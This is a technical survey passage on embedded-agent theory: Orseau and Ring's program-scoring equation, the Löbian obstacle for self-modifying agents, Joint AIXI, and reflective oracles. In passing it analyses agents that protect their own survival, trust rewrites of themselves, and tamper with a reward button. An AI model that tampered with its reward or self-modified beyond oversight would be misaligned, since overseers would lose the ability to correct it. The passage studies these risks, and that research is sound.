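The first figure also equals (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3, the average chance that the shielded heart is alive after each step. A shield without a heart scores 0, so the best two-cell program is the heart with its shield.

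The calculation contains only the probabilities that one arrangement of cells follows another. It has no term for an action, although a spectator might say that the agent defends itself. This remains true for an agent that does more. If the programmers fill a third cell with a repairer, which replaces a lost shield before the next step begins, the heart always has a shield and the program scores 1. The repair that a spectator sees adds one more row to the table of transitions in equation 8.

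### Why the length has a limit and the time does not

Suppose the third cell holds a spare shield instead. The heart dies only if all three gliders arrive, and the score is (1 + 1 + 0.875)/3, about 0.96. With three shields the score is 1, so in a three-step world more shields would not help. In a world that never ends, however, each extra shield improves the heart's chances at every late step. A program one cell longer can therefore always score higher, so no program is best. Orseau and Ring add the bound $\tilde l$ for this reason, and interpret it as the largest number of bits that programmers are ready to write. (A finite world has only finitely many possible first states, so it doesn't need the bound.) The bound applies only to $\pi_1$, so after the first step the agent may grow as far as the environment allows.

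A separate time limit would be redundant, because the environment already determines how much computing gets done before anything else happens. Suppose the repairer is slow and leaves the heart bare for one whole step after each hit. A glider can then arrive before the repair is finished, so the repairer's score drops from 1 to about 0.79, and the spare shield becomes the better use of the third cell.

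Equation 8 also accounts for the side effects of computation. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses the "Heating Up" game, which Nate Soares devised as an objection to AIXI. An agent may take one prize from a box, or get all ten by reversing a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Under equation 8, the program that reverses the hash gets no prizes, and the program that takes the single prize gets one.

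Orseau and Ring claim that AIXI can neither predict nor control the effects of its own computation on its hardware. Wyeth thinks this kind of example is weaker than it seems, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its machine would learn that heavy computation is followed by heat. He changes the example so that the heat makes the hardware take decisions other than those the program computed. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its decisions and never predicts them.

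### A criterion for whoever writes the first program

The only $\arg\max$ is still the one over the first program. It specifies which bits the programmers should write, and the agent does not carry it out. Once the bits are written, the environment determines what happens next. In Orseau and Ring's view, only the process that sets $\pi_1$ makes a genuine choice. The winning program need not represent the utility function at all, and the heart-and-shield agent's program does not represent it.

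Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are also part of the environment. The agent therefore ultimately comes from the world's initial conditions, much as a sequence comes from a random program in Solomonoff's theory. One can then ask which environments are most likely to have produced the bits of an intelligent agent. Orseau and Ring leave this question unanswered. It can't arise in AIXI's framework, because the agent exists from the first step.

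This is hard to reconcile with the maximisation. The definition conditions on each possible $\pi_1$ and compares the results, regardless of how likely the programmers are to write it. If $\rho$ predicted their choice with certainty, every other program would have probability zero, and conditioning on one of those would give zero divided by zero, as with the 5-dollar note. The agent is now separate from its environment only at the moment $\pi_1$ is chosen, rather than at every step as in AIXI, but the definition still treats whoever makes that choice as outside the environment.

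Orseau and Ring also claim to avoid the problem of self-reference. Any computation an embedded agent performs affects its environment, so an agent that works out the consequences of its actions must also account for the effects of working them out. They argue that their framework needs no special treatment of this, since it only computes each program's value under the environment's constraints and selects the program with the highest value. The selected program handles self-reference to whatever extent increases its value.

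The scoring calculation contains no loop, because a program's value depends on later states of the world and never on the scorer's own output. A program might simulate itself to decide whether to dodge a glider. Each simulation would contain another, and the program would still be computing when the glider hit. The scorer doesn't have to identify the mistake, because $\rho$ already includes the collision. But this works only for someone who can see how every program turns out. A programmer with a finite computer has to judge programs by reasoning about them, and so does an agent that rewrites itself.

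### When the agent must trust its successor

Fallenstein and Soares made this second situation precise. They argue that the formula is also the goal of a self-improving agent choosing its next version, for the same reason that it is a goal for programmers. Such an agent treats its future self as part of the environment and has to convince itself that this part will behave well.

The model simplifies the framework to one observation and one action, which includes the state the agent leaves itself in. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action only with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it isn't.

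Now suppose the proposed action is for the agent to rewrite itself as a successor of the same design. The successor will either use its own fallback, which by assumption is at least as good as the old one, or take an action it has proved to be at least as good as that fallback. To approve the rewrite, the agent therefore has to prove that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. If both use the same formal theory, the theory has to prove its own soundness. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a theory which proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Löb's theorem implies, more specifically, that the theory would prove every action to be at least as good as the successor's fallback, so the agent would approve any action.

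An agent that trusts its future versions too much may never act. For example, an agent might want a button pressed and not mind when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

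With an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent avoids the paradox and presses the button because it can't trust a successor that uses ZFC. But for the same reason it can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite, a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber's proof-seeking Gödel machine has this difficulty too. It also can never prove that a rewrite is strictly better than its fallback of staying the same, because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If the system were inconsistent, a machine that stayed the same might later accept a bogus proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy.

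Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, the agent uses a series of theories, each of which can justify trusting only the one below it, so an agent that starts at level 7 can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. The second, more promising solution is an infinite series in which each theory can justify trusting the *next* one, but only about claims that someone could check step by step, such as "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world" for every $\ell$. Discounted utilities can be put into that form, so the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. They still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* addresses how an agent can reason reliably about successors far more intelligent than itself.

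This argument assumes an agent that reasons about the world by formal proof, which Fallenstein and Soares admit is unrealistic. They expect the problem to persist with other methods, and they cite a system by Paul Christiano and others that uses probabilities instead of proofs and has almost the same paradox. None of this refutes equation 8, which still ranks the programs correctly. If the utility is 1 from the moment somebody presses the button, the procrastinator scores 0 and any program that presses it scores more. But the equation doesn't help an agent or a programmer tell them apart beforehand.

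### What someone has to supply

Equation 8 does not specify $\rho$. Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ (i.e., the universe in which we live)". Human knowledge is supposed to bias $\rho$, so in practice whoever applies the formula must do most of the work of describing the world. Learning $\rho$ from experience has limits too. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a finite agent and its finite environment have a true model, but it has far more states than there are Planck times (the shortest meaningful unit of time in physics) in a trillion years. A proof that learning eventually converges to this model would therefore have no practical significance.

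Finding $\pi^*$ also has to be done from outside the world, since it means comparing the whole futures of all programs up to $\tilde l$ bits. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that critics who find the framework too difficult should blame the real world. He and Ring wanted a more realistic definition and weren't trying to make theorems easier to prove. Wyeth's essay gives some support to this. He writes that a complete theory of bounded embedded agents would have to be something like an optimal program for one's physical machine, and that even an approximate version would seem to solve AI in practice. By that standard, Orseau and Ring wrote down the right problem. Wyeth also tried a model in which an agent like AIXI sends a few bits of advice to a bounded reasoner, which is rather close to an unlimited optimiser choosing $\pi_1$. He gave it up because such a powerful adviser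 left little of interest to say.

Someone also has to choose which part of the environment the utility function reads. Orseau and Ring warn that after the first steps $\pi_t$ may be only a window onto that part, and not the agent at time $t$ as the notation suggests. Suppose the heart can move one cell to the left when a glider approaches. If the window is fixed on the two original cells, the utility falls to 0 as soon as the heart leaves, so the best program keeps it where the gliders can hit it. If the window covers the entire grid, the heart can move freely, but a second heart in a far corner counts just as much, and the best program may sacrifice its own. The formula allows either window. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" and "What does it mean for an agent to live and to die?" among the questions that the framework allows people to discuss, but the framework doesn't answer them,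 even though its scores depend on the answers.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they think it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau had faced a similar worry in the interview, that a mere block of bits loses the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He replied that the traditional framework also admits stones, as policies that ignore every input and always give the same output. And an artificial intelligence that copies itself and spreads over many machines has no obvious boundary for inputs to cross.

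That reply answers the charge that only the new framework is too permissive, but it doesn't quite answer Wyeth and Hutter's point. AIXI's definition specifies a way of being intelligent, namely Bayesian prediction and planning, whose consequences theorists can study. Equation 8 would assign a score to a stone, a shield or a person, and nothing in it explains why the person should score higher. Orseau and Ring prove no theorem about the winning program. They acknowledge that for narrow AI the framework might look like a step back from Russell's bounded optimality, because hiding the loop of actions and percepts makes it harder to reason about what the agent does.

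### Later uses

The framework has had few direct descendants. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), Leuenberger reuses the value equation but interprets each $\pi_t$ as the complete state of a brain, or "mind-state". Leuenberger uses Solomonoff's prior for $\rho$, conditioned on the one mind-state the agent knows it has, and treats that state's position in the sequence as unknown. The value of being in state $a$ is then a sum of the utilities of all mind-states $b$, each weighted in proportion, up to constant factors, to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$.

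Leuenberger applies this to Derek Parfit's teleporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If the replica takes 3 bits more to describe from the traveller's present state than the traveller's ordinary future self would, it gets about an eighth of that self's weight, and the journey is to that extent like dying. So he treats being the same agent as a matter of degree. Other people also get weights, and he argues that sufficiently similar agents would cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The actual weights can't be obtained, and he calls approximating them the grand challenge. He says little about how an agent can influence a sequence that a program has already fixed, except to ask readers to handle it as they handle free will elsewhere.

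*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) restores some of the structure missing from equation 8. It models an agent as an automaton that the environment simulates in a finite region of its own state. The environment must be able to run any program, and its laws must be the same everywhere and act only between neighbours. The Game of Life meets both conditions. The automaton has input cells, output cells and internal cells. If the input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that the internal ones depend on over some number of steps, the automaton behaves like a policy in the familiar picture, receiving observations from a partly hidden world and sending actions to it. Only some arrangements of cells therefore have a boundary between agent and environment, which partly answers the worry about agency.

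Lewandowski and colleagues object that earlier work on universal agents, including Orseau and Ring's, did not consider how to learn with limited capacity. Orseau and Ring do limit the agent, but they don't address how the limits should affect its learning. The 2025 model replaces the external utility with "interactivity", the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given its past. An agent that repeats one action scores near zero because its future is simple, and one that tosses coins scores near zero because its past doesn't help to predict its future. The maximum interactivity depends on the agent's capacity, and under a computable approximation of the measure, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In a test where agents observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained interactivity, and did better with more layers, while interactivity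 collapsed in networks with the usual nonlinear units.

### Standing on the six objections

Equation 8 fully represents modification, death and limited computation, since all three are ordinary consequences of $\rho$. It also removes the obstacle to self-modelling that AIXI faced. The winning program is no harder to compute than the world that runs it, so the true world, including the agent, can be among the hypotheses in $\rho$. The equation doesn't specify how the program represents itself, but Fallenstein and Soares's results apply if it does so by proof.

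Whether a hypothesis has to locate the agent depends on how much of the world $\rho$ predicts. If $\rho$ predicts only the agent's block, a hypothesis that simulates all of physics still needs a bridge rule to find the block, just as AIXI's hypotheses need one to find the camera. Hypotheses need no bridge rule when $\rho$ predicts the whole world, but the designer's utility function then has to pick out whatever matters. Predicting the whole world also allows utility to depend on the state of the room, so that taping down a reward button doesn't increase it, although someone has to define a clean room in terms of physical states.

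In the example of the two rooms with two buttons, A pays the presser $1 and B pays the other copy $3. Suppose the programmers write one program, which the environment copies into both rooms. "Press A" earns each copy $1 and "press B" earns each $3, so $\pi^*$ presses B. The result is similar for a Newcomb predictor that reads the program after the programmers write it, because the score covers everything the code causes, including the prediction. The definition is less clear if the other copy was in its room before the programmers began. If $\pi_1$ is a free input, nothing they write affects that copy, and pressing A earns $1 more than pressing B. If $\rho$ is a universal mixture over whole sequences of states, conditioning on $\pi_1$ also changes the weights of its hypotheses, and writing a program that presses B becomes evidence that the program in the other room presses B too.

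## Predicting actions and percepts with one universal model

Orseau and Ring's final equation drops AIXI's loop of actions and percepts, and with it most of AIXI's theory. A much smaller fix keeps the loop and changes only what the agent predicts. AIXI predicts its percepts and treats its actions as inputs. The modified agent applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole record, including actions, so it has beliefs about what it will do as well as what it will see. Wyeth writes that he thought of this years ago and was convinced he had solved the problem. Other researchers mostly assumed, without proof, that the idea fails, so Wyeth and Hutter set out to check.

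### From a joint distribution to an agent

Write $h_{1:t}$ for the history $a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t$ and $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$. The joint distribution is

$$\xi_U(h_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(h_{1:t}).$$

Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and is a semimeasure over whole histories. One can picture it as a program that prints an action, a percept, another action and so on. The formula resembles AIXI's mixture $\xi^{AI}$, but without the double bar, because no symbol is now an input.

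To plan, the agent still needs an environment. Wyeth and Hutter get one by keeping the joint model's predictions of percepts and dropping its predictions of actions:

$$\mathrm{env}(\nu)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \prod_{i=1}^{t} \nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

If a joint model gives the actual actions of two steps probability 0.5 each, and the percepts that follow them 0.8 and 0.9, the history has joint probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. The environment derived from this model leaves out the action probabilities, so it gives the percepts probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, using the policy that earns the most expected reward in the environment $\xi^U := \mathrm{env}(\xi_U)$.

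If every hypothesis paired a policy with an environment, and the weight of each pair were the product of two separate weights, the map would return AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI therefore gains only from hypotheses that relate the agent to its world. Solomonoff's prior favours such hypotheses. A world with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a world with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

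### Actions as evidence

Expanding the definition shows what happens when the agent considers an action:

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\, \nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t) := \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

(Wyeth and Hutter's printed formula for the weights leaves out the prior weight $w_i$, but their derivation requires it.) The numerator contains the probability that hypothesis $\nu_i$ gave to the action $a_t$, so each action shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. In AIXI's mixture, only percepts can change the weights.

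In the earlier example of two copies in separate rooms, button A gives $1 to the copy that presses it, and button B gives $3 to the other copy. An agent might give equal prior weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the other copy is certain to press A, and the agent presses A with probability 0.9. Under the second, the other copy is certain to press B, and the agent presses B with probability 0.9. If Joint AIXI considers pressing A, it raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so the chance of receiving $3 from the other copy is 0.1 and A is worth $1 + $0.30 = $1.30. If it considers B, that chance is 0.9 and B is worth $2.70, so it presses B. AIXI would leave both weights at 1/2, value A at $2.50 and B at $1.50, and press A.

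Philosophers call this the difference between causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause, holding fixed everything the action can't influence. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that, as Meulemans and colleagues put it, would be the best news to learn one had performed. Their example, the twin prisoner's dilemma, has the same structure as the two buttons. Causal reasoning leads to defection (button A), and evidential reasoning leads to cooperation (button B).

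Evidential reasoning looks much worse when an action is a symptom. Suppose half the population carries a gene that causes an illness with utility −10. Nine in ten carriers chew liquorice, as does one in ten of everyone else. Chewing liquorice is harmless and gives a pleasure with utility 1. The expected utility is 1 − 9 = −8 given chewing and −1 given abstaining, so an evidential reasoner gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that it carries the gene. Defenders of evidential reasoning usually reply that someone who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more from chewing. The weight formula is consistent with this reply, since an action shifts the weights only to the extent that the history hasn't already done so. But the reply helps only if the history contains something like the craving.

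Joint AIXI only partly resembles evidential decision theory. It plans many steps ahead, but its prediction of today's percept doesn't depend on what it intends to do tomorrow, even though that intention might also be evidence. Wyeth and Hutter call this somewhat short-sighted. They also describe a mixture that reverses the order of the construction by turning each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging, so the weights depend on how well each hypothesis predicted percepts, not actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either $\xi^U$ or $\xi^{AI}$ does. In the two rooms, however, the weights stay at 1/2 and an agent using this mixture presses A.

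### An environment that copies

Percepts are harder to learn when the model must also explain the actions. Wyeth and Hutter show this in a very simple environment. Each action is a bit, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action, so the actions 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the history 11 00 11 11. A person would see the rule within a few steps and play 1 from then on.

AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the actions are. If the copying environment has prior weight 1/16, the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence of observed rewards never falls below 1/16. A joint hypothesis has to predict the actions too. Suppose the history is 11 00 11 1, three complete steps and a fourth action, and only two hypotheses matter. The first tosses a fair coin for each action and copies it into the reward. Its prior weight is 1/16, and the four coin tosses multiply that by another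 1/16, leaving 1/256. The second is a 5-bit program that prints 1100111 and then stops. It has predicted every bit so far, so it keeps its full prior weight of 1/32, eight times the weight of the copying hypothesis. The joint model therefore gives the correct reward a probability of only 1/9, and gives the other 8/9 to nothing coming next.

An adversary who chooses the actions can make this happen again and again. The construction comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studies whether Solomonoff's prior can learn a pattern in some bits of a sequence when the remaining bits are arbitrary. The adversary picks a number $n$ and computes better and better approximations to the prior. Whenever it finds that extending the current string by some bit gives a string with probability above $2^{-n}$, it adds the opposite bit. Each addition excludes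 a continuation with at least $2^{-n}$ of the probability, so the process must stop. At that point the two possible continuations have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. But a program given only $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits to encode, can follow the same procedure, print the same string and then wait forever. This gives the string a probability of about $1/n^2$, ignoring constant factors. For $n = 20$, that is 1/400, while the two continuations together have at most 1/524,288. The adversary joins such strings for larger and larger $n$ and plays the result as actions in the copying environment.

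The probability of the correct reward then falls clearly below 1 infinitely often, and the total probability that $\xi^U$ assigns to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. The total under $\xi^{AI}$ stays above a fixed positive number, so no constant factor makes $\xi^U$ as good a predictor as $\xi^{AI}$ on all sequences. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the comparison also fails in the other direction, and they expect learning from actions to be an advantage in some cases.

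This is a fairly mild failure of prediction. Lattimore and colleagues note that the correct bit's probability never drops below some positive constant, and that the missing probability goes to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong bit. But for an agent, an ending means no more reward. Suppose joint AIXI has reached 11 00 11, with four steps left and the same two hypotheses. If it plays 1, it expects a 1/9 chance of getting a reward of 1 now and 3 later, which is worth about 0.44 in total. If it plays 0, it refutes the program that stops, gets nothing now and expects 3 later. It therefore plays 0, giving up a reward to avoid an ending that would not have happened.

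### Repairing the prediction

Solomonoff himself preferred a version of the prior that rules out endings. It divides the probability of each possible next bit by the sum for both bits:

$$\hat\xi_U(b \mid x) = \frac{\xi_U(b \mid x)}{\xi_U(0 \mid x) + \xi_U(1 \mid x)}$$

After the sequence 11 00 11 1, the program that has stopped contributes to neither the numerator nor the denominator. Only the copying hypothesis still prints output, so the correct reward gets probability 1.

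Lattimore and colleagues prove that this works in general. If a computable rule correctly fixes some of the bits in a sequence, the normalised predictor's probability for those bits converges to 1, however erratic the other bits are. This is because a program that first breaks the rule at a certain bit marks that position, so it can be converted into a program that prints the history up to that point and halts. Along any infinite sequence, such halting programs have a vanishing share of the total weight. Wyeth and Hutter extend the result to agents, showing that the normalised joint model learns every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses all the actions.

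The last step of the 2011 proof relies on a theorem its discoverers had shared only privately. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report finding no public version and give a different proof, which also shows how quickly the errors shrink. They suspect that the failure without normalisation occurs only for some versions of the universal prior.

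Bauwens and Kuznetsov's error bounds are weaker for a model that also predicts the actions. The error at a step is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct bit. If a deterministic environment's percept is a single bit that depends only on the latest action, and the rule can be described in $k$ bits, the errors of AIXI's own mixture add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant over an unlimited number of steps. For a 20-bit rule that is about 14 plus the constant. An adversary can push the normalised joint model's total error past any number, even in an environment that always returns 0, although the total grows very slowly. The sum of its *squared* errors stays finite, which is enough for convergence. For general rules, the bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove grows exponentially with $k$, and they don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible.

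### Chance, and the missing adversary

All these guarantees are for deterministic environments. Suppose a slot machine pays out with probability 0.7. Nobody knows whether the normalised joint model's estimate converges to 0.7 when an adversary chooses which levers the agent pulls. Lattimore and colleagues left the stochastic case open in 2011, and Wyeth and Hutter doubted that the result would extend to it.

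Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, settles the question for a different predictor. Its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may also consult it. The proof builds a hybrid hypothesis that pays out with probability 0.7, like the machine, and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the actions. If the hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses, the predictor's total loss can exceed the hybrid's by only a bounded amount. The two agree on every action, so the difference comes entirely from the percepts, and the predictor's estimates for the percepts must converge to 0.7. The bound on the expected sum of squared errors grows only linearly with the length of the rule. The argument doesn't apply to the ordinary prior, because its forecasts are harder to compute than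 any of its hypotheses, so the hybrid isn't among them. Kusum states that the ordinary case remains open.

The adversary also weakens the negative result, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence. In the small example, it played 0 exactly where playing 1 would have completed the string on which its model failed. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about what joint AIXI does. Its actions are harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its true history is probably not a sample from any of them. Meulemans and colleagues make the same criticism in the language of game theory, where an agent has a "grain of truth" if its beliefs give some weight to the truth. Joint AIXI probably lacks one, and the usual theorems about Bayesian learning don't apply to it. It is therefore unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well in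 ordinary environments. This is a weaker objection than the one its critics had assumed, but Wyeth has since called the approach a worse theory of intelligence than AIXI.

### Which objections the repair touches

Joint AIXI makes the most progress on copies and counterfactuals. It can treat its choice as evidence about a copy's choice without many rounds of experience. It also avoids dividing zero by zero when it considers taking a 5-dollar note instead of a 10, because the universal prior gives every finite history some probability. But conditioning on a very unlikely action can make an unlikely hypothesis dominate. Suppose that under a hypothesis with 99 per cent of the weight, the agent takes the 5 with a probability of one in a million. Under another hypothesis, with the remaining 1 per cent, the agent takes the 5 half the time and receives a 100-dollar bonus when it does. Given that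 the agent takes the 5, the second hypothesis is about 5,000 times as likely as the first, so joint AIXI expects the bonus and takes the 5.

The agent can now model itself in part, since it predicts its own actions, but all the hypotheses it uses to do so are simpler to compute than the agent itself.

The model can represent modification and death, but they remain a problem because of how the agent plans. Wyeth describes a robot, suggested by Samuel Alexander, that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms scrambles its decisions. Suppose the reward is 10 for working properly in such a room, 1 for scrambled behaviour and 4 for staying outside. A joint model can learn that the robot's actions in the room are random. Joint AIXI ignores that prediction when it plans, because its formula maximises over every future action, so it expects 10 and goes in. Wyeth prefers an agent that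 maximises only over its current action and predicts the later ones. This agent expects 1 if it goes in, so it stays outside. However, it relies on predicting its own behaviour correctly, and the convergence theorems cover only percepts.

Predicting actions as well as percepts changes self-location slightly. A program that simulates all of physics no longer needs the agent's actions as input, because it can read them off the simulation along with the percepts. It still needs a bridge rule to find both. Reward remains part of the percept, so joint AIXI has the same reason as AIXI to tape down its reward button, and it needs at least as much computation to choose that action.

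## Making the agent one of its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes it exactly. Adding more powerful hypotheses usually doesn't solve this problem, because planning with them makes the agent harder to compute as well.

### Why the hypotheses never catch up

In matching pennies, one player wins when the two coins show the same face. If a program plays this role, its opponent can run the program on the history so far, work out which face it is more likely to show, and show the other one. The program then wins at most half the rounds on average, although a player who knew the opponent's code could win them all. Since the opponent is also a program, only an uncomputable agent could learn to respond well to every computable opponent. Two such agents would fall outside each other's priors.

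Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that exact AIXI isn't even limit-computable, although a version that accepts any action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best is. Giving the hypotheses a halting oracle, a device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't solve the problem. Programs with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general they can't predict each other.

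Game theorists met the same difficulty. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, if each player's prior has a grain of truth. Using the theorem requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each round $t$, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until round $t$ or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, and that strategy is in the class too. But once the class includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains every best response.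 According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class that works.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

The solution depends on a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced. A query to the oracle consists of a program $M$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $M$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. Writing $M^O$ for the program run with oracle $O$, the oracle is reflective if its answers satisfy two conditions for every query:

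$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad\qquad \Pr(M^O = 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

If the program always prints 0 or 1, the second condition applies exactly when the probability of a 1 is below $p$. When the probability equals $p$, neither condition applies, and the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

The conditions also cover programs that may never finish. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.7. Between those numbers its answer is unconstrained, so in effect it can divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion. This turns a semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

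Consider a program $M$ that queries the oracle about $(M, 1/2)$ and prints the opposite of the result. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that $M$ prints 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were below 1/2, $M$ would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to return 1 every time, making $x$ equal to 1. If $x$ were above 1/2, $M$ would print 1 less than half the time, and $x$ would have to be 0. Only $x = 1/2$ is consistent. $M$ then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the oracle may randomise. If $M$ queries the oracle about $(M, 0.3)$ instead, the same reasoning gives $x = 0.7$.

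If a program $M$ instead *repeats* the oracle's answer to $(M, 1/2)$, the oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or toss a fair coin, and each choice makes itself correct. There are therefore many reflective oracles, which give different answers about programs like this one.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

A graph shows why the program that contradicts the oracle doesn't rule out a reflective oracle. The horizontal axis shows the oracle's current probability $x$ of answering 1, and the vertical axis shows the probabilities that the conditions allow in response. The only allowed value is 1 when $x < 1/2$ and 0 when $x > 1/2$. Every value from 0 to 1 is allowed when $x = 1/2$, so a vertical line joins the two pieces. An oracle is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, which is at the middle of the vertical line. If the oracle had to give a fixed answer, the graph would have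 no vertical line and would jump over the diagonal.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's proof does this for all queries at once. It uses a space with one coordinate for each query and one for each program's probability of printing 1. The proof relates each program to its own next step, so it never has to run a program to the end. For example, a program about to toss a fair coin gets the average of its two continuations' probabilities. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a consistent point. The theorem requires that there is always an allowed response, that any mixture of allowed responses is also allowed, and that the allowed responses include their limits. All three conditions hold because the oracle may randomise at ties.

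The proof doesn't explain how to find such an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a search that finds one. At stage $k$ it considers tables of rounded answers to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, and rejects any table that conflicts with their output so far. A table that passes may still lead to a dead end later, when a slower program prints something, and the search then backs up and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search backs up past any stage only finitely often and every answer eventually settles. The resulting oracle is therefore limit-computable. Reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, because their random answers leave out too much information.

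### Players as ordinary parts of the world

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose an action without simulating anyone. Suppose it has actions 0 and 1, with expected utilities $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}.$$

This number is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle on $(E, 1/2)$ and takes the action it returns. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, then $E$ prints 1 with probability 0.375, and the agent takes action 0. Since the agent makes only one call to the oracle, its program always finishes, and other agents' programs can safely refer to it.

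When two such agents play matching pennies, each agent's $E$ refers to the other agent. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be their probabilities of showing heads. For the player who wants a match, $E$ prints heads with probability $s_2$, so that player shows heads if $s_2$ is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The other player does the reverse with $s_1$. Only the game's Nash equilibrium, $s_1 = s_2 = 1/2$, satisfies the oracle's conditions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. This approach treats an opponent as an ordinary program, while classical game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world.

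The oracle therefore also determines which equilibrium the agents play. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road can both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin. One oracle sends both left and another sends both right. If the drivers consulted different oracles, each would confidently but wrongly predict the other's behaviour, and they would collide.

These agents reason causally. They compare actions while holding the other programs fixed, so in the two rooms with two buttons, each copy presses A.

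### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies the same idea to AIXI, whose hypotheses can then include environments with reasoners as powerful as itself. Leike and colleagues give a full construction and prove a claim about the optimal policy that the 2015 paper stated without proof.

Every hypothesis is now a program with access to the oracle, which fills in the missing probability of programs that may not finish. The agent averages these hypotheses, giving more weight to shorter programs as AIXI does. A program with the same oracle can compute this average, so the average, unlike AIXI's, is itself one of the hypotheses.

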